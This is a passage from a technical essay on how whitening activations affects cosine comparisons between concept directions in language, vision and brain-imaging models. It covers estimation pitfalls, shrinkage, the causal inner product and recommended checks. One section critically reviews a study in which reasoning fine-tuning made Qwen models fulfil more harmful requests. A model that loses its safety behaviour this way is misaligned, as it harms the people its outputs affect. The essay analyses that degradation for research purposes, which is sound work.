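Whitening ordinary trained probes can give a very different cosine from whitening the mean differences for the same concepts. In the middle row of the table, the whitened cosine is 0.98 for the penalised probes and 0.02 for the mean differences. Both figures are correct, but the first compares two particular probes that respond mainly to axis 1, while the second compares the concepts' effects. Whitening the activations before training avoids this discrepancy. The covariance is then the identity, so the simple penalty changes the weights to Wδ/(1 + λ). This shortens them without changing their direction, so the cosine no longer depends on λ.

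When a linear classifier is trained with a penalty, whitening its inputs can change its weights substantially. Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, trained penalised logistic regressions on brain-imaging measurements to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy people. They whitened pairs of related measurements, such as the volumes of the left and right hippocampus, and multiplied the trained weights by Wᵀ to convert them back to the original measurements. The classifiers were about as accurate as before, with an AUROC of 0.762 instead of 0.764 for bipolar disorder. But only three of the seven measurements with the largest weights for bipolar disorder were still among the top seven. Without a penalty, whitening and converting back would have returned the same classifier,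 so the weights changed because the penalty was applied in different coordinates.

### Every full whitening gives the same cosine

*Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five ways to whiten data, including ZCA. PCA whitening uses W = Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ, which omits ZCA's final rotation back to the original axes. Cholesky whitening factorises Σ⁻¹ as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and uses W = Lᵀ. The other two, ZCA-cor and PCA-cor, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, then whiten using the resulting correlation matrix.

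All five whitening matrices give the same cosine. Whitening requires WΣWᵀ = I. Since W is invertible, Σ = W⁻¹W⁻ᵀ = (WᵀW)⁻¹, and therefore WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The dot product of two whitened mean differences is δAᵀWᵀWδB = δAᵀΣ⁻¹δB, which doesn't depend on the choice of W. Their lengths don't depend on it either, so neither does the cosine. The same is true for whitened probe weights. Kessy and colleagues write W = QΣ^(-1/2), where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. Changing W therefore only rotates or reflects the whitened vectors together, which doesn't change the angle between them.

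The two-dimensional example confirms this.

| Whitening | δA = (3, 0) becomes | δB = (0, 3) becomes | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −4 | −0.8 |
| PCA | (0.71, 2.12) | (0.71, −2.12) | −4 | −0.8 |
| Cholesky | (2.24, 0) | (−1.79, 1.34) | −4 | −0.8 |

Computing only the cosine doesn't require constructing W. Solving Σy = δB for y and taking the dot product of y with δA gives the numerator, and the same calculation with each vector paired with itself gives the two squared lengths.

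The choice of Σ affects the cosine, and papers on language models use the term "whitening" with different matrices, several of which Feucht compares. LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues for erasing a concept from activations, uses ZCA with the covariance of the activations. ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, multiplies by the inverse, rather than the inverse square root, of a matrix computed from uncentred activations. The "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues uses the covariance of the rows of the model's output matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary item. That covariance measures how output weights vary across the vocabulary rather than how activations vary across inputs, so the resulting cosine can differ from the whitened cosine defined here.

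### What ZCA is good for

Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitening transformations, ZCA gives the smallest average squared distance between the original and whitened activations, both centred. For a whitening W = QΣ^(-1/2), this distance is d − 2·tr(QΣ^(1/2)) + tr(Σ), where d is the number of coordinates. Only the middle term depends on Q, and its trace is largest when Q = I, which is ZCA.

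This closeness helps when each coordinate has its own meaning. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that an image is still recognisable after ZCA whitening but not after PCA whitening. *Detection and Removal of Hyper-synchronous Artifacts in Massively Parallel Spike Recordings* relies on the same property. When electrodes record many neurons at once, electrical interference can copy a spike from one channel to others. In a simulation, ZCA removed the copies and kept the original spikes in their own channels, including spikes that really occurred together. It lost some of these simultaneous spikes only when they were unrealistically frequent. PCA whitening would also have removed the correlations between channels, but each output coordinate mixes channels, so a researcher couldn't have read off which neuron had fired.

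With ZCA, a researcher can identify which of a language model's own coordinates contribute most to a whitened overlap. In Case B, for example, the whole dot product of 9 comes from axis 4. ZCA has no advantage for computing the cosine itself.

Plain ZCA is less suitable when a few coordinates are very large, as in some Qwen models, because those coordinates dominate the squared distance it minimises. Kessy and colleagues recommend ZCA-cor for keeping the whitened coordinates similar to the originals, since it maximises the average correlation between each whitened coordinate and its original.

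### When the choice of method does matter

Many researchers modify the whitening matrix to keep it stable, and the methods can then give different cosines. Truncation, for example, keeps only the k directions with the largest variances. ZCA and PCA still give the same cosine as each other if they keep the same directions, but not the same cosine as full whitening. If we keep only axis 1 of the running example, the cosine becomes 1 in Case A and −1 in Case C. In Case B it is undefined, because neither mean difference has any component on axis 1.

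Another modification, a form of shrinkage, adds a small constant ε to every variance before inverting, which replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + εI)⁻¹ in the cosine. ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening still give the same cosine if they all start from Σ + εI. ZCA-cor adds the constant after standardising the coordinates, so its cosine can differ. With ε = 1 in Case A, ZCA gives a cosine of 0.043 and ZCA-cor still gives 0.022.

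Partial whitening can cause larger disagreements between whitening methods. To keep some of the correlation between the left and right sides of the brain, Petiton and colleagues replaced the whitening matrix W with αW + (1 − α)I, using α = 0.3. This mixes the whitened coordinates with the originals, so it makes sense only if each whitened coordinate corresponds to an original one, as in their ZCA-cor method. In the two-dimensional example with α = 0.5, ZCA gives a cosine of −0.38. PCA whitening gives either −0.37 or 0.93, depending on whether the software arbitrarily returns the second eigenvector as (−1, 1) or (1, −1).

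### Word associations that changed after whitening

The word-embedding association test measures bias by comparing cosines between word vectors. One version tests whether the names of musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than the names of weapons are. Each name's score is its average cosine with pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant words. The effect size is the instruments' mean score minus the weapons' mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across all the names. A positive effect size means that instruments are more closely associated with pleasantness than weapons are.

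Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after ZCA whitening. They estimated each model's mean and covariance from up to 100,000 words or sentences and added ε = 0.001 to the variances. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors from 0.997 to 0.001.

That drop is weak evidence that whitening itself had an effect, because Ono and colleagues also subtracted the mean vector, which alone removes most of the average similarity. The spread of the cosines is more informative. After whitening, their standard deviation was 0.042, close to the 0.036 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. If the variance were as concentrated as Quemy found in GPT-2 small's final layer, centring alone would have left the cosines spread across most of the range from −1 to 1.

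Of the 70 results, 48 did not change in significance after whitening, 12 were significant only before it, and 10 only after. The table shows some of the effect sizes. GloVe and word2vec are older models that give each word one fixed vector, and unsup-RoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa trained to produce sentence vectors.

| Model | Association tested | Raw effect | Whitened effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
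| word2vec | Male names with careers, female names with family | 1.89 | 1.81 | Stayed |
| GloVe | European-American names with pleasantness, African-American names with unpleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 | Vanished |
| unsup-RoBERTa | Instruments with pleasantness, weapons with unpleasantness | 1.47 | 0.15 | Vanished |
| GPT-2 | Instruments with pleasantness, weapons with unpleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05 | Appeared |
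| GPT-2 | Mental illness with "temporary" words, physical illness with "permanent" ones | −0.01 | 1.55 | Appeared |

Eight of the 12 associations that vanished came from the three tests of racial bias. BERT lost all three associations, GPT-2 lost two and RoBERTa kept all three. Of the ten that appeared, four were in tests of flowers against insects or instruments against weapons, three in tests of gender, two in tests of illness and one in a test of age. GPT-2's effects changed sign in two gender tests, for example from −0.58 to 0.69 for mathematics and the arts, but neither effect was significant before or after whitening.

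The results for instruments and weapons are the easiest to judge, because people associate instruments with pleasantness very consistently. The raw GPT-2 vectors gave the opposite association and whitening corrected it, but in unsup-RoBERTa whitening removed the expected association. Nobody knows the right answer for the racial tests, so whitening may have shrunk their effects either by removing an artefact or by weakening a real association.

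Ono and colleagues therefore also compared the cosines with human ratings of similarity. In GPT-2, whitening raised the rank correlation with ratings of 353 word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, which was much less uneven before whitening, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. On pairs of sentences, whitening lowered the correlation for BERT from 0.63 to 0.58. These figures support whitening in GPT-2, but not as a routine step for every model and task.

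The average raw cosine didn't reliably predict how many conclusions would change. RoBERTa had an average of 0.954 but only one changed result, while word2vec had an average of 0.059 and three changed results. Some changes may mean little, because an effect close to the significance threshold can cross it after a small shift. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the raw and whitened results together. They didn't test how much their results depend on the choice of ε or on the text used to estimate the covariance.

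### A high score from a single direction

Whitening can also change the conclusion when the measurement isn't a cosine. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether image models represent a combination of concepts as a sum of one vector per concept, so that the activation for a red square is roughly a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. The researchers estimated each vector by averaging the activations for images with the same concept value, then calculated R², the share of variance in the activations that the summed vectors reproduce.

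R² has the same weakness as a raw cosine, because directions with large variance dominate it. Suppose colour accounts for all the variance along axis 1, which is 99, while axis 2 contains only noise with variance 1. A sum of concept vectors then explains 99% of the total variance, although shape isn't represented. After whitening, the axes count equally and R² falls to 0.5.

Uselis and colleagues constructed three similar two-dimensional cases. When the activations were exact sums of parts, R² was 1 before and after whitening. When noise obscured part of the structure, R² fell from 0.81 to 0.51. When the activations contained nothing about the second concept, R² fell from 0.99 to 0.56. The final value of 0.56 probably exceeds 0.5 because averages estimated from the same points fit some of the noise. They used PCA whitening, but ZCA whitening would have given the same values, because the two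 differ only by a rotation, which preserves the distances that determine R².

For real image models, including versions of CLIP and DINO, the whitened R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. These models therefore represent combinations of concepts partly as sums. Models with a higher whitened R² were also better at recognising concepts in combinations that hadn't appeared in the probes' training data.

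### Noise normalisation in brain imaging

Neuroscientists whiten brain activity for the same reason, and call it multivariate noise normalisation. An fMRI scan records activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated. Univariate normalisation divides each voxel by its own noise level, whereas multivariate normalisation multiplies the whole pattern by Σ^(-1/2), where Σ is the noise covariance (MRC CBU workshop slides, 2014). Researchers estimate Σ from the residuals, the part of the recording that the experimental conditions don't explain. Σ corresponds to the within-class covariance of a network's activations.

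Walther and colleagues tested the correction in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), using simulations and four fMRI datasets. They compared measures of how different two activity patterns are, including Euclidean distance, correlation and classifier accuracy. Multivariate normalisation made all of them more reliable.

In the running example, with 20 inputs per class, two independent estimates of a true δA of (0, 2, 0, 0) had an expected cosine of only 0.28. Whitening leaves the true difference at length 2 but reduces the average squared error from 10.3 to 0.4 (0.1 per coordinate), which raises the expected cosine to 4/4.4, or 0.91. The gain depends on the concept lying along low-variance axes. If a concept moved activations only along axis 1, whitening would make the estimates less reliable, because it would shrink the concept's effect without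 reducing the noise on the other three axes.

This dependence may be one reason the benefit varies. Ritchie (2022) revisited the question with three fMRI datasets and described the influence of noise normalisation on reliability as unreliable.

Walther and colleagues preferred a further refinement, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. The ordinary squared distance after whitening, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is positive even when two conditions don't differ, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. The cross-validated version, δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂, uses two independent estimates of the difference, so their errors cancel on average. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* applied it to brain responses to 30 scene categories, taking the two estimates from separate scanning runs.

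The same refinement works for the whitened cosine of two concepts. In the running example, a concept with no effect would have an average squared length of 0.4 after whitening, but its cross-validated squared length would average zero. Estimating δA and δB from separate inputs and using cross-validated lengths in the denominator corrects the cosine for noise in the same way as dividing by the split-half reliabilities.

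## When whitening itself gives the wrong answer

The covariance in the running example was known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from a sample of activations. Using too few inputs, or including the concepts' own effects in the covariance, pushes the whitened cosine towards zero however much the concepts overlap. Both mistakes are common, and they are easy to miss because whitening is meant to remove spurious overlap, so a cosine near zero looks like a success.

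### Fewer inputs than coordinates

Suppose a researcher whitens n inputs, each with d coordinates, by their own covariance. If n is at most d + 1, the cosine between two mean differences equals the correlation between the two sets of labels, whatever the network computed.

To see why, put the activations in a matrix X with one row per input, and let **1** be a column of n ones.

1. Subtracting the average activation gives Xc = HX, where H = I − **11**ᵀ/n. The covariance is S = XcᵀXc/n.
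2. Assume that no input is redundant, meaning that Xc has n − 1 independent rows, the most it can have. If n is at most d, S has no variance in some directions and can't be inverted. Software then uses the pseudo-inverse S⁺, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the other directions.
3. The whitened activations are Z = Xc(S⁺)^(1/2). Their Gram matrix, the table of dot products between inputs, is ZZᵀ = XcS⁺Xcᵀ = n·Xc(XcᵀXc)⁺Xcᵀ.
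4. The matrix Xc(XcᵀXc)⁺Xcᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of Xc. Each column sums to zero, and n − 1 of them are independent, so they span every list of n numbers that sums to zero. The projection onto that space is H.

Therefore

ZZᵀ = n(I − **11**ᵀ/n).

The activations have dropped out, and any two whitened inputs have a cosine of −1/(n − 1).

The mean difference for A is δA = Xᵀa, where a has the entry 1/n₁ for each of the n₁ inputs with A and −1/n₀ for each of the n₀ inputs without it. The list b is defined in the same way for B. Both lists sum to zero, so the whitened dot product is aᵀZZᵀb = n·aᵀb, and the cosine is aᵀb/(|a||b|). Apart from scale factors, a and b are the labels for A and B minus their averages, so the cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels.

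Four inputs are enough to show this in the running example's network. The values on axis 1 are noise.

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| Neither concept | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| Only A | (−10, 2, 0, 3) |
| Only B | (−10, 0, 2, 3) |
| Both | (10, 2, 2, 6) |

The mean differences are (0, 2, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 2, 3), the same as in Case B. Their cosine is 0.69, both raw and after whitening by the true within-class covariance. Whitening by the covariance of these four inputs gives a cosine of 0, because the labels are independent. The cosine would still be 0 if both concepts shifted the values on axis 4 by 300 instead of 3.

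Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the result applies to any dataset of up to 4,097 inputs. If the labels are balanced and independent, the whitened cosine is 0. If each concept is present in half of the inputs, and B occurs in 80% of inputs with A and 20% of the others, the cosine is 0.6. Estimating the two directions from separate inputs doesn't help if both sets go into the covariance, because a and b then have no non-zero entries in common and the cosine is again 0. A ridge, a small constant added to every variance, barely changes these results when it is small compared with the variances in the sample.

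At n = d + 1, the covariance can be inverted normally, so the software gives no warning. Above that number, the activations begin to affect the whitened cosine, but only gradually. For two uncorrelated sets of labels that are unrelated to the activations, the whitened cosine has a standard deviation of about √(1/d − 1/(n − 1)). This is zero at n = d + 1 and approaches the isotropic value of 1/√d as n grows. With twice as many inputs as coordinates, it is only 71% of that value.

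### Including the concepts' own effects in the covariance

More data doesn't help if the researcher whitens by the total covariance. Suppose each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, and their effects add. A label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has variance ¼, so

total covariance = Σ + ¼δAδAᵀ + ¼δBδBᵀ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance. The table shows the whitened cosine for Case B when both mean differences are multiplied by the same factor. The accuracy is that of the best linear probe for A when B doesn't change.

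| Size of both differences | Accuracy for A | Within-class whitening | Total-covariance whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 82% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| As in Case B | 96% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Three times as large | Over 99.99% | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The overlap is the same in every row, but the total covariance hides more of it as the concepts become easier to decode.

Let G be the table of dot products between the two mean differences after within-class whitening. In Case B, its diagonal entries are 13 and its other entries are 9, so its eigenvalues are 22 and 4. Adding the concepts' effects to the covariance changes each eigenvalue g to g/(1 + g/4), so 22 becomes 3.38 and 4 becomes 2. The new eigenvalues both approach 4 as the original ones grow. When they are nearly equal, the table is close to a multiple of the identity, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal.

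Total-covariance whitening gives every direction a variance of 1, including the directions along which the concepts differ. If A and B are both very easy to decode, almost all of the variance in each probe's score comes from its label, so the two whitened directions end up as uncorrelated as the labels. The few-sample result is the extreme case, because a linear probe can fit any set of labels perfectly when there are at most d + 1 inputs.

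This mistake is hard to notice when probing for a single concept. Adding ¼δδᵀ to Σ only shortens Σ⁻¹δ, so total and within-class covariance give probe weights that point in the same direction, and using total covariance does not reduce accuracy. The mistake starts to matter when a researcher compares a second direction with the first.

One can avoid the problem by centring the activations within each combination of labels, as in the whitening procedure, and excluding inputs with unknown labels. If the labels for B are missing, the covariance will include B's effect. In Case B, a covariance that includes the effect of just one concept gives a cosine of 0.42.

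### Shrinkage

Even a within-class covariance can be badly wrong when the sample is small. The danger lies in the directions where the estimated variance is too low, because whitening divides by the standard deviation. Shrinkage reduces this danger by blending the estimate S with a multiple of the identity:

Σ(α) = (1 − α)S + α·m·I,

where m is the average of the variances on the diagonal of S. With α = 0, this is full whitening. With α = 1, every direction has the same variance and the whitened cosine is the raw cosine. Adding a ridge ε to S gives the same cosine as shrinkage with α = ε/(ε + m). The choice of α therefore sets how far the result moves from the raw cosine towards the fully whitened one. In the running example, m is 25.75.

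| α | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

A researcher who could pick α freely could report almost any degree of overlap in Cases A and C. It is better to choose α by how well the covariance describes activations that weren't used to estimate it:

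1. Divide the inputs into two parts, with all versions of a prompt in the same part.
2. Compute S from the first part, after subtracting the average for each combination of labels.
3. Subtract the same averages from the activations in the second part, and compute their covariance T.
4. For each α, calculate log det Σ(α) + tr(Σ(α)⁻¹T).
5. Choose the α with the lowest result, ideally averaged over several divisions of the data.

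The quantity in step 4 is, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of the held-out activations under a normal distribution. In a single direction with estimated variance s and held-out variance t, it is log s + t/s, which is lowest when s = t. If t is 1, a correct estimate gives 1, an estimate ten times too high gives 2.4, and one ten times too low gives 7.7. The larger penalty for underestimates is useful because whitening magnifies the directions whose variance is underestimated. An estimate of zero gives an infinite penalty, so the criterion never selects α = 0 when some directions are missing from the sample.

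A few coordinates with very large variance can make this kind of shrinkage too strong. In the running example, three of the four variances are 1, but axis 1 raises the average to 25.75, so α = 0.1 multiplies the smaller variances by about 3.5. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first, as ZCA-cor does, avoids this. Shrinkage then leaves all three cosines in the example at their fully whitened values.

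### A small ridge in a study of reasoning and safety

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a whitened cosine to explain why harmless training can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one.

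Zhu and colleagues estimated a safety direction and a reasoning direction as mean differences at every layer of the original models. For safety, they compared activations at the end of a refusal with activations at the end of a compliant reply, over 520 harmful prompts. For reasoning, they compared correct and incorrect solutions from four sets of science and mathematics problems. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one. They conclude that improving reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety. In the layers they selected for further work, the absolute cosine averaged about 0.13 in both models. Over all 28 layers of the larger model, it averaged about 0.22, and the signed cosine reached −0.75 near the output.

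They estimated each layer's covariance from 600 activations, recorded at the end of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and added a ridge of 0.001. The models' activations have 2,048 and 3,584 coordinates. After centring, 600 activations can vary in at most 599 directions, so at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one have no estimated variance. The ridge is the only variance in those directions, so inverting the covariance multiplies their contribution by 1,000.

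The few-sample result doesn't apply directly, because the safety and reasoning directions come from other texts and so can have components outside the span of the 599 sampled directions. Suppose 1% of a direction's squared length lies outside that span, and the rest lies along sampled directions with a variance of 1. With a ridge of 0.001, the 1% contributes 10 to the whitened squared length and the rest contributes 0.99, so the 1% makes up 91% of the total. With a ridge of 0.1, it would make up 10%. The published figures don't give the actual proportions, but a direction estimated at the end of a full solution could easily have more than 1% of its squared length outside the span of 600 prompt endings.

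In case B, the result can be badly wrong. If the covariance sample does not vary on axis 4, where the concepts overlap, a ridge of 0.001 changes the cosine from 0.69 to 1.00. If the sample does not vary on axis 2 instead, the cosine falls to 0.04. A pseudo-inverse would ignore the missing axis instead of magnifying it, and would give cosines different from these.

Zhu and colleagues state that the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, stays below 400,000, and take this to ensure numerical stability. A computer can therefore invert the matrix without serious rounding errors, but the variances may still be inaccurate. A larger ridge would lower the condition number even if it made the estimate worse.

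They report no raw cosines, null distribution or results for other ridges, so we can't tell how far whitening changed the overlap or how often unrelated directions would reach 0.13. Under the isotropic null, 0.13 is about six standard deviations from zero in the smaller model and eight in the larger one, but that null assumes that the covariance estimate is accurate. The run of negative values across layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer adds to the previous layer's activations and the directions at every layer come from the same texts.

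The covariance also pools harmful and harmless prompts. The original models refused most of the harmful ones, so the covariance probably includes part of the safety contrast, which would push the cosine towards zero. Differences in writing style could push it away from zero. All the correct solutions are reference answers, while the model wrote all the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction includes any difference in style between them. The refusals all use one template that resembles a typical assistant reply. If the safety direction points towards the model's usual style and the reasoning direction points away from it, their cosine would be negative even if reasoning and safety were unrelated.

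The measured effect of fine-tuning fits the cosine in only one of the models. In the larger model, activations for harmful prompts moved away from refusal in all five selected layers. In the smaller one, they moved towards refusal in four of the seven selected layers, and also in layers 27 to 31, where the cosine was more negative than in the selected layers. Another experiment gives better evidence that the safety direction matters. When Zhu and colleagues penalised movement along it during fine-tuning, the rate of harmful replies returned to 10% in the smaller model and fell to 11.3% in the larger one. The penalty used the unwhitened safety direction, so its success doesn't depend on the covariance, but the experiment doesn't test whether the two directions overlap.

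### Whitening by the output vocabulary

Some researchers whiten with a covariance that doesn't come from activations. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) look for a measure of angle that reflects how a language model represents meaning. At its final layer, the model scores each possible next word y by the dot product λᵀγ(y), where λ is the activation and γ(y) is a fixed output vector for that word. A concept such as male or female then has a direction among the output vectors, which researchers estimate from differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king").

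The coordinates of these vectors are partly arbitrary. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by A⁻ᵀ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But it can change the cosines between vectors. Suppose two concepts have output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), these become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. Two concept directions can therefore be orthogonal in one model and overlap in another that always gives the same predictions.

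Park and colleagues resolve this by requiring that causally separable concepts be orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change without affecting the other, as with the language of a word and its grammatical gender. They call any inner product with this property a causal inner product, and propose

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The cosine under this inner product is the same as the ordinary cosine after whitening the output vectors. Directions estimated from final-layer activations need the opposite treatment, because activations change by A⁻ᵀ. They have to be multiplied by Cov(γ)^(1/2), just as probe weights needed Σ^(1/2) when we whitened activations.

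Cov(γ) is a total covariance, which includes all the differences between words that the concepts produce. Whitening by it pushes the directions of concepts that vary independently over the vocabulary towards right angles. Park and colleagues designed the inner product to do this, but it makes orthogonality weak evidence that a model has learned to represent those concepts separately.

Some practical evidence supports this kind of whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break each vector into a few active features, on a model's output vectors. The unwhitened vectors gave no meaningful features.

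Evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) suggests that the original coordinates are less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction at an inner layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They mapped these directions from one language model to another, using either a rotation or an unrestricted linear map. The rotation kept 92% of the unrestricted map's ability to steer the second model. Rotations preserve angles, so independently trained models seem to agree on many of the angles between word directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. Raw cosines are meaningful if only rotations of a representation count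 as the same, but not if all invertible linear changes do.

### Random concepts that also come out orthogonal

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to categories such as "animal". They predicted that if one category contains another, as "animal" contains "mammal", the direction for the larger category is orthogonal to the difference between the two. They also predicted that categories at the same level form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. Measurements on Gemma-2B agreed with both predictions.

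The online essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these patterns appear almost everywhere after whitening. It repeats the measurements with the original code on three new kinds of input:

- emotion words, where joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis instead of lying on its negative side;
- five meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", which gave the same orthogonality and also formed simplices;
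- output vectors with random values, as in an untrained model, which again gave the same geometry.

The second and third results are the most damaging, because there was no learned structure to find. The emotion test is less clear because the expected cosine isn't obvious. Joy and sadness are opposites, but the words are also similar because both name emotions.

The essay also gives a mathematical explanation. If a model had at least as many coordinates as words, whitening could make all the output vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted relations would hold for any invented hierarchy of categories. This argument is closely related to the few-sample result, with words in place of inputs. Real models have many more words than coordinates, so the result isn't exact, but random directions would be nearly orthogonal anyway. Under the isotropic null, the standard deviation of the cosine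 between two directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates is only 0.022.

A reader commenting on the essay suggests another reason for the pattern. The words used to estimate the "animal" direction include all the mammals, and the plot shows these same words. The shared words would lie on the positive side of both axes for any categories, including random ones.

One reply to the objection is to study the concept pairs that aren't orthogonal after whitening. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured causal inner products in three models between 31 concepts, 28 of which were contrasts between two languages, such as English and French. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, which the researchers accept can result from whitening in a high-dimensional space. But the pairs that weren't orthogonal tended to involve related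 languages, which we wouldn't expect if the categories were random.

This is better evidence than orthogonality alone, but some of the overlap comes from how the contrasts are built. English–French and English–German both subtract English words, so they would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three languages' word vectors were orthogonal and equally long. Related languages also share many spellings. Comparing contrasts with no language in common removes the effect of the shared subtraction, but not of the shared spellings.

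A null for this kind of claim should keep the whitening and change only the meanings. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses two such nulls to compare small trees of related words with the geometry of Gemma's output vectors. One shuffles the vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffles them only within each tree, so each tree keeps the same vectors, with the same similarities between them, but in the wrong positions. If a result survives only the first test, the model may have grouped related words together without representing their hierarchy. A similar test on Marinov and colleagues' data would shuffle the language names and check how often the overlaps follow the family tree by chance.

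### Testing the directions of a covariance

Whitening depends both on how unequal the variances are and on the directions in which they are large or small. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, separated these two factors. They wanted to know whether the causal inner product helps to carry a concept direction from one language to another within the same kind of model. Their method whitened the vectors for each language by the covariance of its output vectors, found the best rotation between them, and then undid the whitening. (They used products of uncentred output vectors, but found similar results in later tests with a centred covariance.)

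For comparison, they constructed fake covariances with the same eigenvalues as the real ones but random eigenvectors. These matched-spectrum covariances stretch and shrink the space by the same amounts, but in directions unrelated to the model. The researchers tested 17 models on four language pairs, giving 68 combinations.

| Method | Share of comparisons won against a plain rotation |
|---|---|
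| Real covariance | 50.3% |
| Same eigenvalues, random directions | 51.0% |

The difference between the real and fake covariances was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping high-variance directions in general, rather than from the particular directions in the model's covariance.

Both methods beat the plain rotation about half the time, as they would by chance, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. The test therefore shows only that causal whitening didn't help with this task. The directions could still matter in tasks where whitening does help, such as the similarity ratings for GPT-2, and the test doesn't address whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

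The study's other main finding is that concept directions estimated from activations lie mostly along directions in which the output vectors vary little. On a score where negative values indicate such directions, the concepts averaged −0.28 and were negative in all 17 models. However, random directions also had negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28. The concepts were closer to the low-variance end than random directions in the same model in 13 of the 17 models, all except two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Features from sparse autoencoders and the weights of linear probes also had negative scores in the few models tested.

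Differences between output vectors showed the opposite pattern. In four models, pairs of words that differed in a concept, such as "king" and "queen", differed more along high-variance directions than random pairs did. The same concept can therefore lie at opposite ends of the variance spectrum depending on whether its direction comes from activations or from output vectors. The correct factor for an activation-based direction is Cov(γ)^(1/2), which shrinks the low-variance directions where most of it lies. Multiplying it by Cov(γ)^(-1/2), as if it were a difference between output vectors, magnifies those directions instead.

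Acharya and colleagues also looked for a reason why concepts might lie there, though the explanation is less well established than the location. In four of five models, steering along the high-variance part of a concept direction damaged fluency more than steering along the low-variance part. In gemma-2-2b, the high-variance part raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. They chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, excluding strengths at which the model broke down, and no significant result within that range went the other way. The high-variance directions also held more information about parts of speech in six of eight models, but less in the two Qwen 2.5 models.

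### Four checks on a whitened cosine

The first check is to whiten activations that weren't used to estimate the covariance. On the inputs used for the estimate, the whitened covariance is always the identity in the directions that vary, so it can't reveal an error. On new inputs, the average variance should also be close to 1. If the activations are normally distributed with d coordinates, and the covariance estimate has n degrees of freedom (the number of inputs minus the number of class averages subtracted), the average variance on new inputs is about n/(n − d − 1). This is about 2 when n = 2d and 1.1 when n = 10d. A researcher should also check individual directions, because the average can hide large errors in a few low-variance directions. The mean differences should come from separate inputs as well. This removes the link between labels and covariance that produces the few-sample result,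 but it doesn't provide variances for directions the covariance sample missed.

The next step is to recompute the cosine for a range of α from 0 to 1 and report the whole curve, marking the value chosen on held-out data. One end of the curve is the raw cosine and the other is the fully whitened cosine. In Case B the curve is flat, so the choice of α doesn't matter. In Case C it falls from 0.68 to 0, so reporting only one point would hide how much the result depends on the shrinkage.

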